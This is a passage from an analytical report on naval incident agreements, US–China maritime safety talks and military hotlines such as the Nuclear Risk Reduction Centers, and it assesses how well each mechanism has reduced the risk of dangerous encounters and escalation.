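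The ship then has 15 working days to send a detailed written report, with a chronology, film or photographs, and charts that reconstruct the movements. The instruction calls clear video "by far the most convincing evidence" and explains how to film it. Part of the American ship should be visible in the foreground to give perspective, and the other ship's wake can show how it has been turning. Close-ups taken for intelligence purposes are of limited use because they show the other ship's equipment but not how near the ship came. The fleet commander evaluates the report and keeps the evidence until the results of the next review arrive.

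The same duties apply when Russia makes the complaint. The American units involved must report, and the fleet commander must evaluate their conduct. A delegation therefore comes to the review with its own account of the incidents the other side blames on it. The navy also tells its officers not to classify the details of an incident unless national security requires it.

The two navies base their discussion at the review on the reports and film, and their countries take turns hosting it. Before the first review, held in Washington in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegation to show no interest in secrets, to listen as much as they talked and to accept that the Russians could be right. Winkler recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* that the Soviet delegation's luggage went missing on the way from New York, and Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was.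 Weinel replied that his people had not finished searching it, though he could never explain afterwards why he said this. Alekseyev calmly ordered breakfast, and for the rest of his visit he told people what an honest man Weinel was. The meeting produced a protocol that bars both navies from simulating attacks on the other side's merchant and other non-military ships.

Participants remembered the reviews as unusually frank. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two in the mid-1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a Soviet pilot had violated the agreement and saying the pilot would be punished. Schoette called this "an unheard of event in the history of arms control dialogues". He was exaggerating a little, since the Soviets had made an admission about the late launchers in 1976, but an admiral could discipline a pilot without asking the country's leaders.

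Winkler, who quotes Schoette in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks that privacy made such candour possible. He doubts that an admiral would admit to bad flying after the other side had already put the video on social media. The American naval staff had a rubber stamp, "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", for documents it planned to take to the review. Because the meetings were private, almost everything outsiders know about them comes from the later recollections of American participants, many of which Winkler collected.

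After a review, each navy can tell its crews to change what they do. John Lehman, the US Secretary of the Navy, said at a news conference in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment started to look like a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviet officers also complained about how American aircraft approached Soviet bombers that came out to meet American exercises, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

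Nobody at the review can rule on a dispute between the delegations, and some disputes have lasted. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, then chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained that the agreement still did not specify how close the two sides could come to each other. The U.S. Navy still opposed fixed distances, as it had in 1972. Moss thinks fixed distances may make more sense now, because radar and satellite navigation make distance easy to measure and ships no longer need to be close to watch each other.

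### Did incidents become less frequent?

Pedrozo reports that two years after the agreement entered into force, the number of incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40. He takes these figures from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, but does not say who counted the incidents or how serious an encounter had to be to be included. Other accounts also describe a decline. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and Winkler writes that they dropped substantially during the agreement's first decade. Winkler's 2017 book, *Incidents at Sea*, lists some 250 adversarial encounters, according to Bogart's review of the same title. This list of known cases does not show how often incidents happened in a typical year.

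Even if incidents did fall from 100 to 40, the agreement may not have caused the whole drop. Incidents had already dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before negotiations began. Redden and Saunders attribute this partly to American statements of concern. The numbers rose again in 1970, so a comparison that starts with that year could make the agreement look more effective than it was. The political thaw that made an agreement possible also gave both governments a reason to restrain their crews, and the Soviet admirals who distrusted their young captains might have restrained them without an agreement.

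The yearly number of incidents also depends on how often the two navies meet. In his dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, Winkler writes that several benign years ended when changes in American policy and strategy brought the two navies into greater contact. In a year with few incidents, crews may have behaved better or may just have met less often.

The agreement faced an early test during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when the two governments backed opposing sides and had nearly 150 warships between them in the eastern Mediterranean. No serious incident occurred despite the number of ships, and Pedrozo gives the agreement part of the credit. He had no obvious motive to exaggerate its benefits, since his article argues against a similar agreement with China.

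The cases Lehman described are better evidence than the totals, because in each, one side objected to a particular practice and the other then changed it. They suggest that the review reduced some kinds of harassment, although they cannot show by how much.

### Reviews in years of crisis

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the next review was due in Moscow on 12 May 1980. That April the USS Harlan County, an American landing ship, went to the Barents Sea to observe a Soviet anti-submarine exercise. The United States alleged that Soviet ships and aircraft violated the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April, and American naval officials complained to the Soviet attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed before the end of the month.

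*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes the argument in Washington over whether to go to Moscow. Pentagon officials had already considered postponing the review or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the navy, was now considering a delay too, and one of his vice admirals asked the Pentagon to approve a 90-day postponement if he wanted one. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the Soviet Union could claim a postponement breached the agreement and insist on renegotiating it. He also pointed out that the review existed for complaints like these, so the navy should use it.

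Cifrino's view prevailed, and the Americans went, but they showed their government's displeasure by declining the lavish social events the Soviet hosts usually put on outside the capital. The Soviet officers were offended and kept saying that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Hospitality stayed modest for several years. In 1981 the visiting Soviet delegation toured the Smithsonian museums and a home-and-garden store in Virginia, and in 1982 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger forbade the Americans to spend a night outside Moscow. According to Winkler, the talks themselves remained cordial.

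On 1 September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, flight KAL 007, near the island of Sakhalin. The Soviet navy then tried to interfere with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement". The United States protested through the agreement's channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and that the Soviets did. At the 1984 review Kurth found the Soviet officers open about what had happened and eager to restore confidence.

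Captain Edward Melanson, another veteran of the American delegation, offered a reason. The Americans saw the agreement as technical, but the Soviet navy valued it politically because the agreement let it deal directly with the U.S. Navy, and no other Soviet service had such a relationship. Redden and Saunders add that this standing may have helped the navy compete for money at home. If so, Soviet admirals had reasons besides safety to stop the harassment.

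The United States did postpone a review in 1985, when Weinberger moved it from May to November after Major Arthur Nicholson, an American army officer, was killed in East Germany. The meeting took place in November and the agreement survived, so Cifrino's fear of 1980 did not come true. According to Winkler's dissertation, the reviews were the only direct contact between the two militaries for much of the 1980s, and the officers sometimes used them to discuss other matters.

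The annual review was less suited to disputes over who had the right to be somewhere. In February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in the Black Sea, where the United States was testing Soviet territorial claims. The governments disagreed about whether foreign warships could pass through those waters, and better seamanship would not have resolved that. They dealt with it in a separate joint interpretation of the law on innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross a country's territorial waters peacefully.

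By then other governments had copied the agreement. SIPRI's *Security at Sea* (1990) reprints the ones Britain and West Germany signed with the Soviet Union in 1986 and 1988 respectively. In 1989 the American and Soviet armed forces used the original as the model for an agreement on dangerous military activities on land and in territorial waters.

### After Crimea

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and no review took place that year. Stars and Stripes' *Russian, American naval officials discuss safety at sea* reports that the delegations met in Russia in November 2013. They next met in June 2015, for one day at the American naval base in Naples. Moss also mentions earlier breaks of several years but doesn't give dates.

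The reviews then became regular again. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) lists a meeting in Moscow in June 2016 and another in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017. Delegations met in Moscow in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy (2018), and in Washington in July 2019. The two navies held these meetings while they had little other contact. Copp, a reporter for Stars and Stripes, noted in 2016 that the U.S. Navy had stopped communicating regularly with Russia because of Crimea but had still held the annual meeting. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the U.S. Navy, told her he wished he could have more such conversations with his Russian counterpart.

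It is much harder to show that these later meetings changed anything. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea, once coming within an estimated 30 feet. Richardson said the Americans told the Russians at that June's review that such flying was "just not helpful". Yet in February 2017 Russian aircraft made low passes by another destroyer, the USS Porter, in the Black Sea, and that November, after another review, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. There might have been more passes without the reviews, but nothing in the public record resembles 1983, when Soviet crews stopped soon after the Americans complained.

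One explanation is that the passes were no longer mistakes or excesses by individual pilots. American visits to the Black Sea had risen from a handful each year before 2014 to almost one a month by 2015. If Moscow was using the passes to show its anger at these deployments near its coast, a Russian admiral had little reason to apologise for the passes. The increase in deployments also gave the two sides more chances to meet at close quarters.

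The latest review that either navy appears to have announced took place in Moscow on 25 May 2021. The U.S. Navy said the pandemic had prevented one in 2020, but there has been no such explanation for the years since 2021. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Winkler wrote that year that the war could justify withdrawing from the agreement, though he hoped both sides would keep it. In late 2023 he described the agreement as still in place. The rules and the attaché channel do not depend on a yearly meeting, but without one, neither navy has a fixed occasion to show the other its film or ask for a change in practice.

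The need for a review has probably grown since then. Anthony, Su and Saalman note in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) that Turkey closed its straits to most Russian warships in March 2022. Russian ships bound for the eastern Mediterranean now come from bases in the north, and NATO navies watch them closely along the way.

In February 2026, during talks on ending the war in Ukraine, the United States and Russia agreed to restore the high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. American commanders presented the agreement as a way to stay in contact while the talks continued. The restored dialogue could make it easier to resume the naval reviews. Moscow hosted the last one, so the United States would send the next invitation.

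## Has the US–China maritime forum worked as well?

The American and Chinese militaries have met less reliably than the American and Soviet navies did during the Cold War. They held no talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement between December 2021 and April 2024, though they have met twice a year since then. Their dispute is also deeper, because they disagree about whether American ships and aircraft may gather intelligence near China at all.

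The agreement commits the two defence ministries to talk, but sets no rules for ships or aircraft. Its text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), provides for an annual meeting, expert working groups that study particular subjects and report to it, and special meetings on specific concerns. The suggested topics include search and rescue, communication between ships and avoiding accidents.

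Both sides must agree on the agenda and on whether to hold a special meeting. The rules therefore let either side keep an incident out of the discussion, whereas a commissioner in the Standing Consultative Commission could raise any relevant matter without notice. A party that cannot attend only has to say so in writing, so it can miss a meeting fairly easily.

The annual meeting, which American officials call the plenary, now takes place alongside the second of the year's two working-group meetings. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024), the working group met in Qingdao, China, in November 2024 to review recent encounters between the two forces and discuss safe practice. The plenary, led by an American major general and a Chinese rear admiral, then assessed both of that year's working-group meetings and planned the next meetings.

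Neither government wanted to copy the 1972 agreement. Winkler, a consultant to the American delegation, writes in his U.S. Naval Institute article that the Americans kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because of its Cold War associations. According to a news summary on the regional command's website, China long opposed any agreement on military encounters because it would imply that the two countries were adversaries, as the United States and the Soviet Union had been.

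### The rules of behaviour

For sixteen years, the delegates had no bilateral rules for judging an encounter. In August 2014, a Chinese fighter came within 50 feet of an American P-8 patrol aircraft about 135 miles east of Hainan, an island in southern China. The fighter also climbed in front of the P-8 with its underside showing, so that the crew could see its weapons. That November the two ministries signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (Department of Defense, 2014), whose preamble refers to the 1998 agreement.

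The memorandum's rules for ships borrow from the 1972 agreement, including its ban on simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side. The 1998 agreement had no equivalent of the signals that American and Soviet captains used, so in the memorandum the two ministries adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a set of signals that Pacific navies had developed together.

In September 2015 the ministries added rules for encounters between aircraft, with much looser wording. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) quotes a clause under which crews follow the rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", so a commander accused of a dangerous interception could answer that the mission required it. Under another clause, crews should avoid uncivil language and unfriendly gestures.

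Even so, the delegates can now compare what crews did with a written text. In November 2025 they reviewed typical encounters at sea and in the air and evaluated how both sides were carrying out the rules, according to *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015), Zhou Bo, a fellow of the Chinese military's academy, valued the memorandum as what he called the first confidence-building measure that the two militaries had managed to conclude. He evidently did not count the 1998 agreement.

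### How the two naval forums differ

| | US–Soviet naval review | US–China maritime talks |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules** | Agreed in 1972, together with the yearly review | Agreed in 2014 for ships and 2015 for aircraft, long after talks began |
| **Legal status** | Agreement between governments | Agreement between defence ministries, with non-binding rules |
| **Delegations** | Led by the two navies | Officers from several services, and civilian officials |
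| **Publicity** | Private talks, with most incidents handled quietly | Private talks, but public accusations about incidents |
| **Surveillance** | Both sides accept it at a safe distance | The United States considers it lawful; China objects to it near its coast |

It is somewhat unclear whether the 1998 US–China agreement is binding. Nghien Cuu Bien Dong, a Vietnamese site on South China Sea affairs, describes it as non-binding. But the text has clauses on entry into force and termination, as binding agreements do, and the U.S. Department of State published it in the US treaty series as *Maritime matters, military safety* (1998). The 2014 memorandum is non-binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China*. The difference may not matter much in practice, because the 1998 agreement only obliges the parties to encourage talks "as appropriate".

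Winkler thinks it matters more who signed. The two signatories of the 1972 agreement acted for their governments, whereas defence ministers signed the later ones for their ministries. He argues that one ministry's signature carries little weight in the Chinese system, and he would like the two presidents to sign a new agreement at a summit. That might make a suspension more embarrassing, but China's central leaders ordered the earlier suspensions and could also suspend an agreement they had signed themselves.

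The US–China delegations include more services. At Qingdao the Americans came from the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces, the Coast Guard and the regional command, and the Chinese from the navy and air force. This helps because many of the encounters involve aircraft. But no Chinese service seems to have the stake in these talks that the Soviet navy had in its exclusive link with the Americans.

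The 1998 agreement protects the privacy of the talks, but the incidents often become public before the talks take place. Winkler cites the publicity in 2023 about a Chinese fighter's close approach to an American B-52 bomber. He thinks such publicity leaves little room for the candour of the US–Soviet reviews.

The dispute over surveillance probably matters most. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has rights over the resources in an exclusive economic zone extending up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States holds that foreign forces may still operate there freely. China and several other states argue that their rights in the zone go beyond economic ones. In *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, Kraska and Pedrozo (2016) write that China has long denied military ships and aircraft full freedom of navigation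 and overflight, or made it conditional on notice or consent.

The 1998 agreement covers activities "in accordance with international law", which each government can interpret in its own way. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* presents the talks as an American attempt to settle the disagreement over what the law allows. By 2014 both governments had accepted that they could not reconcile their positions. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command now describes the talks as "not designed to resolve areas of disagreement".

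American and Soviet admirals could limit an argument about a spy ship to how close it had come, because their agreement allowed such ships. If an American delegate asks China to keep a greater distance when intercepting surveillance aircraft, the Chinese side may reply that the aircraft should not have been there.

### Collision, suspension and return

In 2001, three years after the forum was set up, a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft more than 75 miles from Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing in China. China accused the American crew of deliberately turning their larger, slower aircraft into the fighter. Kraska and Pedrozo do not find this claim credible.

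In April 2002 the two sides held their third annual meeting, according to the Office of International Information Programs (2002), a US government agency. The agreement was more than four years old by then, so they had fallen behind the yearly schedule. They described the meeting as professional and cooperative, and said they had identified "common ground and remaining differences". They apparently never agreed on who had caused the 2001 collision. Under the 2015 air rules, the intercepting aircraft should keep a safe distance, but the intercepted aircraft should also avoid reckless manoeuvres. Kraska and Pedrozo read the second instruction as a reference to the Chinese account of the collision.

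China suspended the talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. According to Winkler, Chinese leaders had ordered their defence ministry to break off military contacts several times over the previous two decades, usually because of an American action over Taiwan.

The suspension came during a sharp rise in dangerous interceptions. Between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, the US military documented more than 180 "coercive and risky" interceptions of its aircraft, according to the Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* (2023). Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, said this was more than in the previous decade, the 315th Airlift Wing reported. In December 2022, for example, a Chinese pilot flew within 20 feet of the nose of an RC-135, an American reconnaissance aircraft, forcing the crew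 to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. The Department of Defense's *Defense Leaders See Increase in Risky Chinese Intercepts* describes this incident, a similar one in May 2023, and one that June in which a Chinese destroyer crossed 150 yards in front of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait.

The US military made this count by its own standards. American officials say the vast majority of encounters are safe, but without a yearly total of encounters, outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese pilots flew more dangerously or intercepted more aircraft. The suspension cannot fully explain the increase, because the count starts almost a year before Pelosi's visit, and the two sides had met in December 2021 without stopping the trend.

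President Xi Jinping agreed to reopen military contacts when he met President Joe Biden near San Francisco in November 2023, and the maritime talks resumed in April 2024. Colonel Ian Francis, who led the American delegation, called them the regional command's "primary means" of discussing operational safety directly with the Chinese military, according to VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*.

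In a smaller dispute in November 2024, China refused a meeting between the two defence ministers because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the Qingdao session went ahead. The two sides met again in April and November 2025, during a year of trade disputes, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. In 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they also agreed on the topics for a 2027 working group, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

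Six sessions in under three years is a much better attendance record than before. It is harder to tell whether pilots have become more careful, because the Pentagon does not appear to have published a count for the years since 2023 to compare with the earlier figure.

### Are interceptions the problem, or surveillance?

American critics complain that China uses the talks for political purposes. The annual report of the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), concludes from past cancellations that China treats military contacts as "a tool to punish or reward the United States". The 2022 suspension supports this view, since Pelosi's visit had nothing to do with how crews behaved at sea. The Qingdao session fits it less well. The United States did something similar when it postponed the 1985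 review with the Soviet navy.

Other critics think the arrangements are too weak to change behaviour. A paper for JIIA, a Japanese research institute, describes the contact under the 1998 agreement as useful but questions whether the agreement is a good model for preventing collisions between Japan and China. Kraska and Pedrozo argue that the air rules did harm. The rules say that pilots "should" follow an aviation convention that already binds both countries, and they encourage radio contact without requiring it. They also let each side follow its own national rules on keeping its distance. The two lawyers think this makes existing duties look optional and Chinese violations look like an honest disagreement over the law. Glaser viewed the air rules more favourably in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters* (2015).

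Kraska and Pedrozo are right that the wording is weak, but their own argument suggests that changing "should" to "shall" would hardly have altered a Chinese pilot's behaviour. They say that China understands its binding obligations and chooses to ignore them. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the region, believed that Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive so that American forces would leave. An admiral at a review can discipline a careless pilot but is unlikely to punish one for following orders.

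China blames the earlier decision to send the aircraft. In its statement on the May 2026 session, which CGTN (2026) reported, the Chinese military said it opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China", as well as threats to its sovereignty "under the pretext of freedom of navigation". It had made a similar objection the previous November. The Global Times account of the Shanghai session does not include this objection. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen during that session, so the Chinese side may have wanted to avoid complaining publicly that week.

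The Chinese argument helps explain why surveillance and patrol aircraft appear in so many of the best-known cases, including those of 2001 and 2014. Safer flying would not end the dispute, since China would still object to the flights. But China can object to a flight without its pilots passing 20 feet from the aircraft's nose. Chinese pilots carry out many safe interceptions, and in 2015 China accepted rules that apply even when it thinks the other aircraft should have stayed away.

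China's position could become less convenient for its forces as they operate farther from home. In July 2024, according to the Department of War, Chinese and Russian bombers flew together for the first time into the zone off Alaska where the United States monitors approaching aircraft. If Chinese crews regularly operate near American coasts, as Soviet intelligence ships did by 1972, their commanders will have more reason to care how American forces intercept them.

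## What do hotlines add, and when do they fail?

After the 2001 collision near Hainan, American officials needed to know within the hour whether their crew was alive and could not wait for the next yearly maritime meeting. Governments set up direct lines for such moments, but the word "hotline" covers three different uses. Heads of government send each other messages in a crisis. Duty officers send routine notices, for example of a missile test that the other side's sensors will detect. Local commanders use a line for deconfliction, which means keeping their forces from colliding or firing on each other by mistake.

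Periodic meetings are too slow for emergencies such as false missile warnings. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported five missile launches from the United States, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided not to escalate the alert. Real missiles would have arrived in about half an hour, while the Standing Consultative Commission met twice a year.

A hotline has the opposite weakness. Soviet leaders could have used one that night to ask whether the United States had launched anything, but officials on neither side could have explained why the warning system had failed. Soviet investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, but they needed technical records and time to work that out. The officer at the other end of a hotline usually has neither, and often isn't allowed to discuss the matter. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025), from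 the Vienna research centre VCDNP, lists both advance notices and ways of clarifying suspicious events among the methods that reduced nuclear risk in the Cold War.

### The Washington–Moscow link

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, White House officials were still drafting a reply to one Soviet message when a tougher one arrived. The two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to establish a direct link. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". Each government had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its head of government, according to FAS's *Hotline*.

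The link carried text rather than voice, by teletype over a transatlantic cable, with a radio circuit in reserve. Written messages gave translators time to work and left both leaders with an exact record, so neither had to rely on an interpreter's version of a conversation. Operators tested the link every hour, often with literary passages that were unlikely to be mistaken for political signals. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* records that the governments agreed in 1971 to add two satellite circuits. Under the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1984), they added facsimile machines, which could transmit maps and charts.

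The two governments first made serious use of the link during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. The United States used it to prevent the Soviet Union from misunderstanding American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, according to a commentary printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the link. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft flying toward the area were going to investigate. Two days later Kosygin used the link to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

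The two governments used the hotline again during the 1973 war, but each also chose to send an important signal by other means. The most alarming Soviet message of the war, Leonid Brezhnev's warning that he might send troops to the region, reached Washington through the Soviet ambassador. American officials responded by raising the alert level of their forces without explaining this to Moscow, because they expected and wanted Soviet intelligence to notice.

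### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Senator John Warner, who had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as Secretary of the Navy, and Senator Sam Nunn wanted something broader than a hotline between leaders. In 1983 their working group proposed centres that would keep a 24-hour watch for events that could lead to nuclear incidents. The two sides could also have used them to discuss nuclear doctrine and to stay in contact during an act of nuclear terrorism. The centres would have combined a hotline with some of the work of a review forum.

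The governments agreed to much less, as *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes. Under an agreement of 15 September 1987, each set up a notification centre, the United States in its State Department and the Soviet Union in its defence ministry, to exchange the messages that other agreements required. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations. CIA reports from the time suggest another explanation. They describe American delegates proposing wider uses, such as notice of military exercises, and Soviet delegates insisting on nuclear matters alone.

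The American centre began work on 1 April 1988, according to the U.S. State Department. Its staff work in three eight-hour shifts and follow written procedures for each kind of notice, and the agreement requires an officer qualified in Russian to be on duty at all times, according to the department's *NRRC Watch Center*. The centre has two back-up sites and connects to Russia through both satellites and undersea cables, Hammer (2023) reports in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*. Officers test the line with the other side every two hours.

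Most of the messages are deliberately routine. Negotiators set the format and required contents of each notice when they write an agreement, so officers can send it without a minister's permission. The American centre exchanged about 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. By 2022 it was handling nearly 5,000 a year with all its partners, according to counts its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov. Of these, 2,073 came under New START, with 891 from Russia and 1,182 from the United States. Most of the rest concerned conventional forces in Europe.

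These numbers show that officers kept exchanging messages, not that this prevented a war. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede this and say any reduction in risk depends on who reads the messages and how they react. They still judge the centres effective against accidental escalation, but their case rests mainly on two incidents. Gottemoeller also has some attachment to the system, because she once ran American arms-control policy as an under secretary of state.

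On 11 September 2001, the United States was raising the alert level of its forces, and the ordinary line between the American and Russian militaries had gone down after a plane struck the Pentagon. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told Moscow through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Officers had no standard format for this message, but they had a working connection and a recipient who would pass it on. In 1973, Washington had raised its forces to the same level but sent no such message, because that alert was directed at Moscow.

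The other incident happened in January 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. The scientists had notified the Russian foreign ministry in advance by the usual procedure, but for unknown reasons the notice never reached the early-warning crews. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice sent to the Russian centre would have reached the right people. That seems likely, since the centre is inside the defence ministry, though no one can test it.

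### Questions about cyberattacks

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for formal inquiries about cyber incidents. This made sense because a government that finds hackers in its power grid may not know whether the other government is behind them, and the centres already had staff on duty at all hours.

The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, a week before the American presidential election. American officials later told reporters that the Obama administration had sent Moscow a warning about interference in the election, and the Russian reply was reportedly noncommittal. Washington had already publicly accused the Russian government of directing the hacking, so it was not asking about an ambiguous event, and a Russian duty officer could hardly have admitted that the accusation was true.

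Cyber messages have remained rare. The American centre recorded 26 between 2017 and 2022, including those exchanged with members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe as well as with Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say that the organisation's procedure for sharing such information was first used in 2020, over the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers broke into American agencies through a software supplier. Governments probably find it harder to report cyber incidents than missile launches, which everybody can see, because asking about an intrusion can show the intruder what the victim has detected.

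### What still passes between Washington and Moscow

Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and its routine notices under the treaty stopped. The United States kept sending its own until June, hoping that Russia would resume. In December 2023, American officials told Hammer that the total number of notices from Russia would probably fall below a tenth of the 2019 level. Officers at both ends still tested the line, and Russia still gave notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

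This arrangement appears to have outlasted New START, which expired in February 2026. On 12 May 2026 Russia tested its Sarmat intercontinental missile, and the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that Russia had notified the United States and other countries. TASS said such notices go through the risk reduction centre. This is only the Russian account, but DW reported that the Pentagon confirmed in 2022 that Russia had "properly notified" it of an earlier Sarmat test.

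Two weeks after the 2026 test, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov declared the strategic stability dialogue with Washington "closed" (Aris, 2026, *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*). Yet that July, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Russian officials had kept repeating their commitment to launch notices and crisis communication. Routine notices seem easier to continue than talks because nobody has to make a new concession or appear beside the other side's officials. But they are less informative than they were. The New START notices helped to show where Russia's missiles and warheads were, whereas Russia can announce a test without revealing this.

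In March 2026 two members of Congress, William Keating and Michael Baumgartner, proposed giving the American centre a basis in law. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8086* (2026), would require the centre to have translation from Russian and Mandarin Chinese available at all times. In 2020 the centre's staff worked in six languages, all European, according to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*.

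### The line between Indian and Pakistani generals

Since 1971 a telephone line has connected the Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations, who manage the two armies' day-to-day operations. Their staffs normally speak every week. In February 2021, after discussions over this line, the two directors announced that their armies would stop firing across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India had counted more than 5,000 ceasefire violations in 2020. Firing nearly stopped after the announcement and remained rare for four years. Press reports attributed the decision to secret talks between senior officials, so the generals may have done little more than carry it out. They still needed the line to give both armies the same order at the same time.

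The hotline helped less in April 2025. Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan, and the two armies began firing across the Line of Control again. The military operations staffs discussed the firing by telephone on 29 April, but it continued. India launched missile strikes on Pakistan on 7 May, and four days of fighting followed.

Pakistan's director, Major General Kashif Abdullah, called his Indian counterpart, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, at 3:35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May. They agreed to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air at 5 p.m., as the Indian foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced that evening. Each side then accused the other of breaking the agreement. Ghai sent a message about the breaches the next day, and on 12 May the two men spoke again and agreed to consider reducing troop numbers near the border.

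President Trump said that the United States had mediated the ceasefire, while India maintained that the two armies had arranged it directly. The Congressional Research Service says only that the United States "facilitated risk reduction" between the two countries that spring. Both accounts can be partly true. Outside pressure may have helped persuade the governments to stop, but someone still had to set a time and make sure that both armies received the order. The two generals had the authority to do this and already knew how to reach each other. But they had no way to establish who was behind the Pahalgam killings, which was what the governments were fighting about.

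### Calls that China did not take

When the American and Chinese aircraft collided on 1 April 2001, the two governments had a direct telephone link between their leaders, set up in 1998, but none between their defence ministries. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador in Beijing, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific. He knew senior Chinese officers personally, but they did not take his calls. A Chinese assistant foreign minister met him about twelve hours after the collision.

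The American and Chinese defence ministries opened their own line in 2008. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Its defence ministry said a few days later that the atmosphere was not right for dialogue because the Americans had shot down the balloon. China had suspended the maritime talks the previous August.

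One explanation is that the Chinese officials who answer the phone have no authority to say anything. The Communist Party leadership controls China's armed forces directly, and an officer who improvises an answer to an American takes a serious personal risk. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a Chinese government unaccustomed to "routine communications that are not constantly overseen from above". This fits the long silence of 2001, when officials in Beijing may not have known what had happened either. It explains 2023 less well, since someone in Beijing had enough authority to refuse the call and publish a reason.

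Chinese officials also worry that a reliable hotline would encourage risky conduct. If American commanders could always call to calm things down, they might send more aircraft along the Chinese coast. China took this position in its August 2023 paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting, which put preventing crises before controlling them and condemned states that call for lower nuclear risks while creating crises. The concern is reasonable in principle, because people may drive faster with a seat belt on. But American forces flew near China for decades without a reliable hotline, so withholding one has not kept them away.

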